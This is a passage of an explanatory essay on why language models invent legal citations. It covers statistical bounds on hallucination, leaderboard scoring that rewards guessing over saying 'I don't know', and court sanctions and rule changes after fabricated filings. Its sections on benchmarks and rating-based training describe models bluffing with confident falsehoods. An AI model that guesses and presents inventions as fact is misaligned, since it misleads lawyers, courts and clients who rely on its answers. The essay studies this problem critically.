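Both results depend on the assumption that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. That is reasonable for page numbers, but not for new mathematical theorems, which a model can reach by steps that anyone can check, or for legal arguments that follow from premises. The theory therefore applies better to fabricated citations than to misrepresented authority, since a reader can often work out from a decision whether it supports a point.

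### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and Vempala's first theorem left out prompts and the possibility of answering "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both. A revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

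Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then make a test pile, half of it valid statements in the proportions in which they occur in training text and half errors drawn at random. Any model can sort the pile. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Call the share it sorts wrongly err_iiv, for "is it valid", and the share of errors in its own writing err. Then

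err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of sorting error. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of false statements in the model's writing as to the sorting error rate. True statements below the threshold raise the rate of false statements indirectly. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. The true ones among them are few and each has a tiny probability, so the rest of that probability must go to false statements.

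In a legal version, each case name might have one correct reference and 999 plausible wrong ones. "I don't know" is also valid, which makes two valid answers, so the theorem for prompts subtracts 2/999, or about 0.2 percentage points. If a model sorts 15% of the pile wrongly and δ is 1%, the error rate for the references it writes must be at least 2 × 15 − 0.2 − 1, or about 29%.

For arbitrary facts there is a way to estimate the error rate without sorting anything. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose a collection of legal writing contains ten million citations. Eight million are to 40,000 leading cases, each cited 200 times, and the other two million are to cases cited once each. The singleton rate is 20%, because two million is a fifth of ten million.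 (Those cases make up 98% of the distinct cases in the collection, but the rate counts every mention.)

For arbitrary facts, the theorem's lower bound on a base model's error rate is the singleton rate minus 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where |E| is the number of wrong references per name, N is the number of training examples and δ is the model's miscalibration. With ten million citations and 999 wrong references per name, the first two corrections are 0.2 and 4.2 percentage points, so a base model trained on this collection should invent at least 15.6% of its references, less any miscalibration. With only ten thousand citations, the second correction would be about 90 percentage points, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The bound holds with at least 99% probability, and it cannot be improved much, because Kalai and colleagues also give a method that comes close to it.

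A model with a perfect memory would be right about all two million cases that appeared once in the training text. Its errors would fall on cases that never appeared, and the number of once-cited cases indicates how many of those there are. The theorem also assumes that people ask about cases in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to research an obscure point asks about unfamiliar cases far more often than the training text mentions them, and should expect a higher error rate.

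*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the amount of novelty in the training set changed the hallucination rate as Kalai and Vempala predicted.

### Why well-known references also go wrong

The singleton rate explains made-up birthdays better than made-up publications. People publish to be read, so a book or article tends to appear in many places, such as the author's website, a CV, library catalogues and other people's footnotes. Kalai and Vempala concluded in their first paper that it was not statistically necessary for models to invent references to publications. Yet models were notorious for inventing them, and the 2026 paper acknowledges the difficulty.

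Kalai and colleagues argue that a model may store this kind of fact poorly even when the evidence is plentiful. The numbers inside a model have to encode grammar, arithmetic and the plots of novels as well as citations, and they do not keep each title in a separate slot as a database does. Statisticians call the resulting mistakes approximation error. The paper illustrates it with an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

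Reported court decisions are probably repeated in training text more often than birthdays but less often than books. Legal databases repeat the leading decisions many times, while many trial-court rulings are never cited again. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which makes facts that appear only once more common there than on the web. Nobody in this debate has published the singleton rate for American case law, so the 20% above is an illustration rather than an estimate.

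Neither explanation quite covers *Mata*, because Schwartz gave ChatGPT no case name to complete. He assumed in his requests that supporting cases existed. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar prompt, about "The 15 Elves of San Salami", which has no true completion. The only correct reply to such a prompt is that the things requested don't exist, and training text rarely contains such replies. They are especially rare in legal writing, because a lawyer who searches for authority and finds none usually drops the argument and publishes nothing about the search.

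### Scoring that rewards a guess

Lawyers rarely use a base model directly. Developers could post-train a model to say when it has found no authority. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field evaluates models has given developers too little reason to do so.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know", even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine marked answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

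Their remedy is to attach a confidence threshold, t, to each question and tell the model what it is. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose that a model's best candidate for the tolling argument has a 30% chance of being a real case that supports it.

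| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.30 | Answer |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.125 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the model has a 30% chance of gaining one point and a 70% chance of losing three, which comes to 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. It should stay silent. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.)

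For legal research, the threshold for answering should surely be high. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) points out that a wrong citation can reach a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention means one more lookup for a lawyer. Demir found that six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of items where the correct one was missing.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects a simple safeguard. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. In one condition, the model just answered. In the other, it answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

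| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the safeguard | Net score | Net score with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but improved every net score. Developers would therefore leave it out if they cared more about an accuracy-based leaderboard than about wrong answers. An earlier pair of OpenAI models shows the same conflict. On these questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

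Telling the models the marking scheme helped somewhat, and all four abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, they all scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A lawyer who adds "cite a case only if you are sure" to a prompt can expect some improvement but should not rely on that instruction.

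The experiment is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about causes. It shows that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad, but not that models guess because developers chased those scores. Nobody retrained a model under the new marking to see whether it invented less. Another possible cause is post-training that relies on people's ratings. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, mentions experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance, so such training could encourage bluffing even if every benchmark changed its rules. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors also worked at OpenAI. That has no bearing on the algebra, but it is convenient for a company that sells language models to trace the problem to the way the whole field marks its tests.

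The proposal also assumes that a model has some usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Researchers have found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which makes the assumption more plausible. Without such signals, a penalty could make a model more cautious about every citation but could not help it choose which ones to withhold.

### Whether invention is inevitable

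Some computer scientists have argued that no training or marking scheme can eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They describe a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct output, given by a function f that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from f's on at least one question.

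The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. An endless table has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. Each cell holds one model's output for one question. The proof defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that its answer to the first question differs from the first model's, its answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. A variation makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions, and since any single model forms a list of one, the result covers every model that a computer can run.

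The mathematics is sound, but it has little to do with invented cases. The theorem states that every model fails on some possible set of truths, and the proof constructs that set to contradict the model. The Federal Reporter was not constructed that way. The tasks that Xu and colleagues list as certain to cause errors include printing every string of a given length and deciding statements in certain formal logics, which are hard because of the amount of computation they take. Finding out what is printed at 925 F.3d 1339 takes one lookup, so fabricated citations are errors on a problem within a model's computational abilities. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucinations on such problems.

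The theorem also counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination. If "I don't know" is always available and never counts as an error, the diagonal construction cannot show that a model giving that answer hallucinates. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers some questions outside its training data will still be wrong in some formal world. They also say that their main theorem does not apply to a system that can consult an outside source of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a fixed table of questions and answers with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. A legal version would print a citation only after finding it in a register of decisions, so it would never have produced *Varghese*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*,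 a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

The theorem's infinitely many errors could all fall on questions that almost nobody would ever ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply to the theorem along these lines in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They hold that this "innate" inevitability cannot explain the practical problems people have with models.

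Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe more precisely what a system gives up by abstaining. Imamura considers a system that may answer yes, no or "abstain", and asks how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. In a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, no computer program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it is free to abstain on everything else. It must leave some of these statements unanswered or get some wrong. But Imamura notes that this limit disappears where a procedure exists for settling every question, as it does for arithmetic with addition alone. The same is true of a finite list of published decisions. Imamura adds that the existence of such a procedure does not guarantee that a particular language model follows it.

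*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies what an algorithm can gain by being allowed to make errors. The algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. Earlier work required it to stop making mistakes eventually. This paper lets the mistakes continue forever at a limited rate, and proves that the collections of languages the algorithm can handle depend strictly on the rate allowed, so tolerating errors widens its range. That trade-off may be acceptable in a program that writes fiction, but it doesn't suit legal briefs, which need only a handful of authorities, all of which must exist.

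### The tipping model

Restrepo and colleagues, who studied the *Mata* sanctions, argue that fabrication is partly deterministic. A model can write sound legal analysis for some time, they say, and then start producing false authority once it crosses a threshold that can be calculated in advance.

Their model is a drastically simplified version of attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Real systems have many attention units, called heads, in many layers. Restrepo and colleagues use a single head, and replace words with four types of content, each represented by a short list of numbers, or vector:

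- A, neutral facts: (0.4, −0.3, 0)
- B, correct legal analysis: (0.8, 0, 0)
- C, an unusual legal question: (−0.2, −0.2, 0)
- D, legal falsehood: (0.9, 0.5, 0)

At each step the head takes a weighted average of all the vectors so far, giving more weight to those that resemble the latest one. It then outputs the type with the largest dot product with that average. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.) The prompt is ACCA, which stands for facts, two parts of an unsettled question about tolling, and another fact. The head outputs A twice and B six times. At the next step D's score, 0.477, exceeds B's, 0.472, so the head outputs D, which stands for falsehood. Restrepo and colleagues present this as the point at which *Varghese* would appear.

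The arithmetic is right, but the choice of vectors guarantees the result. As correct analysis accumulates, the average moves towards B. B's dot product with itself is 0.64, but its dot product with D is 0.72, so a long enough run of correct analysis must end in falsehood. If the first number in D were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the dot product of B and D would be 0.56, which is below 0.64 and removes the reason for the flip. Restrepo and colleagues chose these numbers by hand and did not measure them in a language model.

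They also call the unusual question the main destabilising element, and warn that a chatbot is most likely to fail on the unsettled points where a lawyer most needs help. Their own numbers suggest that the unusual question instead delays the flip to false output. The vector for C has a lower dot product with D (−0.28) than with B (−0.16), so it favours correct output over false output. Deleting the two C tokens from the sequence, with everything else unchanged, makes the flip come after four correct tokens instead of six. The warning may well be sound, but the singleton argument supports it better, since the training text contains the least information on unsettled points.

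Restrepo and colleagues describe the tipping model as an intentional simplification and compare it to simplified models of atoms in physics, which can predict how a whole material behaves. Physicists trust those models because they have checked them against real materials. The equivalent check would be to have real language models write long briefs and record where the invented citations fall. If the tipping model is right, invented citations should cluster after long runs of sound analysis, and the length of those runs should change with the prompt as the formula predicts.

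## The view that the fault lies with whoever files unchecked text

On the third account, the tool is lawful, the duty to check authorities is much older than the tool, and whoever signed the filing is responsible for the breach. Most courts and professional bodies that have faced the problem take this position. It is compatible with either of the other accounts, which concern why models invent cases, so a judge can penalise a lawyer without settling that question. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, Elrod (2026) cited OpenAI's explanation of hallucination and accepted that the tendency comes from the way developers train and build these systems. She wrote that it had "no end in sight", but still fined the lawyer.

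Supporters of this view usually compare the model to a junior colleague. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) likens a lawyer who hands work to an AI system to a senior partner, who should always review an associate's writing. The comparison rightly holds the lawyer responsible but understates how much checking is needed. A partner who has known an associate for years may reasonably check some things lightly, partly because an associate who invents a case risks their career, whereas a model has no career to lose. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court held that no filing should contain any citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", which is a stricter standard than ordinary supervision.

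### The duties behind it

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, anyone who presents a paper to a federal trial court, lawyer or not, certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. The signer must form that belief after an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief is not enough without a real inquiry. What counts as reasonable can change as lawyers learn more about a tool. In 2023 Schwartz could at least say that he had never heard of a chatbot making up cases. Elrod wrote in 2026 that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". Rule 11 limits a penalty to what will deter the signer and others in the same position, and it normally makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

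Judges also have inherent power, an authority to protect their own proceedings that does not depend on any statute. It allows fines, suspensions and disqualification, but often requires a finding of bad faith. Rule 11 does not apply in appeals courts, which combine this power with Appellate Rules 38 and 46. Rule 38 lets them award the other side's expenses and up to double costs when an appeal is frivolous, and Rule 46 lets them discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar".

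Professional rules apply whether or not a judge notices a problem. Most American states base theirs on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), which require lawyers to be competent, to supervise the people who work for them, and to be candid with the court. Candour includes not knowingly making a false statement of law, and correcting any false statement already made. The word "knowingly" limits this duty at the moment of filing, since a lawyer who never looked up a case does not know that it does not exist. Once the other side points this out, the lawyer does know, and staying silent becomes a breach. This is one reason judges pay so much attention to what lawyers do after a challenge.

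The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. According to Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*, lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the technology, though they may draw on someone else's expertise. They must also keep up as the technology changes. The committee speculated that lawyers might one day have to use generative AI. It let the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but lawyers must always review a model's citations and analysis before filing them in court, and correct the errors. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

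### *Ayinde* and the English position

English judges had come to much the same view by June 2025. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) gave the judgment of a two-judge Divisional Court on two cases that other judges had referred to it.

Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council and cited five cases that did not exist. The reference she gave for one belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, Forey drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain it. The law centre that had instructed her sent the reply. A judge ordered Forey and the centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

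Forey denied using AI for her research. In a second witness statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in her search results without realising what they were. Sharp noted that nobody had produced evidence that the fake cases came from such a summary. In Sharp's view, Forey had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI tools and then untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The court referred Forey to her regulator but chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because there were questions about the people who had trained and supervised her.

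The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and a related company. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, did legal research with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it without checking it. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented ruling was attributed to the judge reading the papers, which Sharp took as a sign that nobody had meant to deceive the court. She held that the client's mistakes did not excuse the solicitor, and referred Hussain to his regulator too.

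Sharp's general rule is that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments. She also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask whether they had. Fault still depended on each person's role. A paralegal who had done as she was told bore no blame, but her supervising solicitor faced a referral because he responded inadequately to the council's warning.

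A tax tribunal had suggested telling the tool not to answer unless it is sure. Sharp doubted that this would materially reduce the risk and insisted that the output be checked. Her own judgment shows why second-hand accounts need checking, because its appendix wrongly records that Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 each. He fined them $5,000 jointly.

### *Fletcher*: false quotations and evasive answers

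Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, was defending a colleague against sanctions. A trial court had ordered him and their firm to pay about $33,000 in legal fees for failing to investigate a client's claims before suing. The Fifth Circuit set the order aside in January 2026, but Hersh's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. Most attributed false words or holdings to real decisions. The brief falsely attributed the sentence "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices" to the Supreme Court, and stated that another court had reversed a penalty that it had affirmed.

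When the court asked Hersh to explain, she wrote that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and sent more questions. She then named six sources. Elrod's court checked the case summaries on the free sites and found none of the false quotations. The other two sources, Casetext and vLex, were generative AI products. Hersh now admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Elrod concluded that AI had written most, if not all, of the brief, that Hersh had checked none of it, and that she had probably also used AI to answer the court.

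The penalty was $2,500, and Elrod wrote that it would probably have been lower if Hersh had been frank. The previous June, a magistrate judge had found that Hersh acted recklessly in another case. Hersh's evasion was an additional ground for the penalty. Elrod held that submitting a brief full of invented quotations is itself an abuse of the judicial process, and that failing to check it is conduct unbecoming a lawyer.

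### *Whiting* and *Dec*

Two other appeals courts issued rulings within three weeks of each other in March 2026, and the penalties were far apart.

Writing for the Sixth Circuit in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) addressed three appeals arising from a fireworks show in a Tennessee town. The judges found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs, not counting possible typing errors. They ordered the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply copies of every authority and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. Irion and Egli provided none of this. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassing them.

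Bush first applied Rule 38, which requires no bad intent. An appeal can be "frivolous as argued" if the lawyer's arguments are frivolous, even if better ones were available, and he held that arguing from invented cases qualifies. But Rule 38 covers only expenses and costs. To fine the lawyers, Bush had to use the court's inherent power, which required a finding of bad faith. Under his test, he had to find that the appeal was at least partly meritless, that the lawyers knew or should have known it, and that they had an improper purpose. He found their purpose improper because they had tried to use the courts to get a result that the law did not allow.

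That reasoning would apply to almost any invented citation in support of a losing argument, so it comes close to treating the citation itself as proof of bad faith. Bush had stronger evidence in the lawyers' refusal to explain themselves. He ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals, double costs, and $15,000 each, and referred them to the chief judge for possible discipline. He wrote that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". He also counted it against them that they were already appealing against sanctions and that both had been disciplined before for a lack of candour.

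The lawyer in the Seventh Circuit's *Dec v. Mullin*, decided on 30 March, received only a public reprimand. Her brief in an immigration appeal cited two nonexistent cases and included one imaginary quotation, all in the section on how closely the appeals court should review the decision under appeal. She denied using AI and described herself as "way too technologically challenged" to try. She supposed that she had copied the passage from an older brief, which she could not find. She apologised and took responsibility. Chief Judge Brennan found her denial plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported a point that nobody disputed. The court was also somewhat troubled that the government's lawyers had missed the errors.

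Much of the difference between the two penalties comes from the number of errors and how the lawyers behaved afterwards. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing *Dec* with *United States v. Farris*, another Sixth Circuit ruling. Both courts held lawyers to the same duty and neither required bad faith, but the harm to the client and the extra work for the court weighed heavily in *Farris*.

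*Dec* is harder to reconcile with *Ayinde*. Both lawyers denied using AI for research, and both traced the false cases to earlier material of their own that they could not produce. The Seventh Circuit accepted this explanation and only issued a reprimand. In *Ayinde*, Sharp found Forey's similar explanation incoherent, thought it might conceal a contempt, and wrote that a reprimand alone would be enough only in exceptional cases. Forey had given more grounds for suspicion, because she had refused to explain the errors and had also cited false cases in another court. Still, an English lawyer in the position of Dec's counsel could reasonably have expected a referral to the regulator.

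The court found that the lawyer had used AI to write the brief in *Fletcher*, but not in *Whiting* or *Dec*. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out that the *Whiting* court presumably did not know whether the lawyers had used it. This fits the view that the filer is at fault, since a lawyer who copies a non-existent case has failed to check it, whether it came from an old brief or a chatbot.

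### The range of penalties

Judges have continued to disagree about how severe to be. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Fourth Circuit Admonishes DC Lawyer Over Nonexistent Case Cites* (2026) reported that the court went no further than a reprimand. In July, a federal judge in Michigan found that government lawyers had cited a non-existent case, probably with the help of AI, and imposed no sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes that case and a Seventh Circuit ruling from the same day. The Seventh Circuit majority merely reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care, while Judge Hamilton, dissenting, counted "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations and wanted sanctions.

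The Seventh Circuit had been stricter only weeks earlier. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which one lawyer wrote the brief and another signed and filed it without reviewing it. The court ordered the signer to pay $5,000 and referred the matter to the state's disciplinary body, while the writer received a warning. The ruling shows how much responsibility this view places on the lawyer who signs, perhaps too much, since the writer was better placed to know where the citations came from.

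Fines of a few thousand dollars are common. A magistrate judge in New York put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, in an order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Some lawyers have since had to pay thousands more. In May 2026, however, an Indiana judge cut a recommended sanction from $7,500 to $2,000, citing guidance from the Seventh Circuit (Konnath, 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*).

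Paying the other side's legal fees can cost much more than a fine. In July 2026, a Texas bankruptcy judge awarded nearly $30,000 against a lawyer and his clients and ordered the lawyer to take six hours of AI training, according to UIC Law Library. Some judges also remove lawyers from cases. One in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Courts often refer lawyers for discipline if the lawyers give no good explanation, as in Law360's *11th Circ. Refers Atty For Discipline Over Suspected AI Entries*, or show no remorse. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred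 To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

A past sanction can also count against a lawyer in another state. Calvert reports that a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer, appear in a case there. A federal court in Wyoming had sanctioned Morgan the year before over motions citing eight non-existent cases, and the Massachusetts judge saw no sign that he had learned from it.

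The most severe sanction is to end the case. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, entered a default judgment in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* against a party whose lawyer had kept filing false citations after warnings. Such an order punishes the client for the lawyer's failure. In *Whiting*, Bush declined to penalise the client because there was no evidence that the client had taken part. This concern is weaker when the litigant wrote the filing. An English judge struck out an appeal by Bandla, a former solicitor, against his removal from the profession. Bandla had himself cited 25 non-existent cases.

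Judges have also begun to expect opposing lawyers to catch invented citations. In *Noland*, the court fined the offending lawyer $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the opponents, who had not reported the false citations and seem to have learned of them only from the court. The ABA Journal reports that judges have since used stronger language about lawyers who miss an opponent's invented cases.

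### Whether courts need new rules

If lawyers already have a duty to check what they file, a special rule for AI may be unnecessary. The Fifth Circuit considered such a rule after *Mata*. Its draft would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI to prepare a document or that a person had checked the AI-generated text. The court received thirteen comments, and many of the commenters argued that Rule 11 and the appellate rules already required accuracy. It dropped the draft and posted a reminder on its website. Elrod stood by that decision in *Fletcher*, calling the existing rules "well equipped" for these cases, although she wrote that the problem was getting worse.

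Other courts and bar associations have chosen differently. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida added a promise about legal authorities to the statements that everyone makes when signing a court document (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). Demir mentions proposals in Texas and California, and The Daily Record (2026) reports that New York has been amending its rules to keep out fictitious authorities.

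| Place | What the signer or lawyer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Certify that no generative AI was involved, or that a person checked its text | Dropped |
| Florida | Represent that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| Texas | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |
| California | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, as part of a lawyer's duty of candour | Proposed by the State Bar |

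These rules come in three broad types. A disclosure rule requires filers to tell the court that they used AI. This warns the judge and the other side where to look, and it would have saved Elrod's court two rounds of questions. But lawyers may not know that they have used AI. Forey suggested that she had read AI summaries in search results without recognising them, which was unproven but plausible. As AI spreads through search engines and word processors, nearly every honest filer will have to disclose something, and the warning will lose its value. A judge who suspects a particular brief can still ask, since Bush held that questions about whether and how lawyers checked their citations do not intrude on confidential legal advice.

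A certification rule, such as the Fifth Circuit's draft, requires the filer to state that someone has checked any AI-generated text. It may cause a hurried lawyer to stop and think. The objection that it repeats existing duties is strong, because a signature under Rule 11 already certifies a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can sign the certification just as carelessly.

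Verification rules require cited authorities to be real, whatever tool was used to write the filing. Florida has chosen this approach and barred its lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) infers that the burden on court staff prompted the change. The justices, however, said they mainly wanted a uniform rule because local courts had created a patchwork of requirements. They adopted the amendment without first publishing it for comment, and it was already in force when the comment period ended on 11 August.

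The wording of the Florida amendment adds something to existing duties. The older promise, that there are good grounds for the document, holds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise, that the cited authorities exist, has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, a signer who checked carefully and was still deceived has made a false representation, though the judge may choose not to penalise it. The amendment also removes a familiar excuse. Forey and Bandla both argued that their legal points were sound even if the cases were not. A general promise that an argument has a basis in law leaves some room for that excuse, but a promise that the authorities exist does not. American judges had already rejected it under the old rules, so the practical gain may be small for lawyers. It could be larger for self-represented litigants, whom the Florida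 rule also covers and who are unlikely to have read those decisions.

Florida's phrase "accurately cited" leaves a different gap. It plainly covers fabricated citations, but it is less clear whether it covers a real case cited for a point the case does not support. The Texas proposal expressly mentions quotations and holdings. However, it covers a holding only if it is "fabricated", and a lawyer who has overstated a real one will say that it was a matter of interpretation.

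### The case for holding makers liable

None of these courts penalised OpenAI or any other maker, but this is weak evidence that judges think makers blameless, because sanctions enforce duties to the court, and the maker of a chatbot is not a party and has signed no filing. Whether it should compensate people who lose money because of an invented case is a separate question, mostly for the law of negligence, contract and consumer protection. *Fletcher* does not address that question. Elrod quotes *Negligent AI Speech*, an article by the law professor Jane Bambauer, but only for the point that hallucinations become harder to guard against as models improve.

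The argument for sharing liability with the makers of language models is partly that they know their models invent things. OpenAI has published an explanation of why this happens, so it can hardly call an invented case unforeseeable. Some companies even sell their tools specifically for legal research. Makers are also well placed to prevent the harm, because they can build a citation lookup into the product once for every user, whereas the courts' approach depends on each user remembering to check. And the harm often falls on people other than those who failed to check. Clients may lose arguments or have to pay part of a fee award, and opponents pay their lawyers to search for cases that were never decided.

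Makers of language models can answer that a lawyer is a trained professional with an independent duty to check, and that a free search would have exposed most fabricated citations before anyone suffered a loss. Letting lawyers pass their fines on to a software company would also weaken the reason for fining them. These are good answers to a lawyer in Schwartz's position, but they are weaker against a self-represented litigant, who may not know what a case reporter is, or an opponent who never used the product.

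The arguments for blaming only the filer are weaker when the tool's maker is a legal publisher. Sharp lists reputable publishers' databases among the authoritative sources against which lawyers should check AI output, but publishers now sell generative AI alongside those databases. Demir mentions filings that came before a federal court in October 2026, whose author had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for some points of law and admitted not checking them. The author should have read the cases, but a customer who pays for reliable legal research has a better complaint than someone who asked a general chatbot. UIC Law Library notes that law firms buy such products partly so that somebody will answer for mistakes. In the Wyoming case, maker and user overlapped, because the eight false citations came from an AI platform belonging to Morgan's own firm.

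The best-known American case on an AI developer's liability for invented legal material is a defamation suit. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which the plaintiffs accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and because the journalist had not believed the claim. That reasoning would help a developer whose user ignored similar warnings. It is less relevant to a company that advertises its product as dependable for legal work, or to a user who believed the false output.

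Legislation could settle the matter, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does not. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a lawyer recover a fine or a client recover the value of a lost claim.

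## Whether models represent anything beyond patterns of words

The parrot objection and the statistical account differ on what happens inside a model when it writes a false citation. If a model represents only the form of words, nothing inside it should distinguish a real citation from an invented one of the same form, and developers would have no signal they could use to make it abstain. Researchers can look for such a signal because they can read every number an open model computes to produce its next token.

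### Familiar and unfamiliar names

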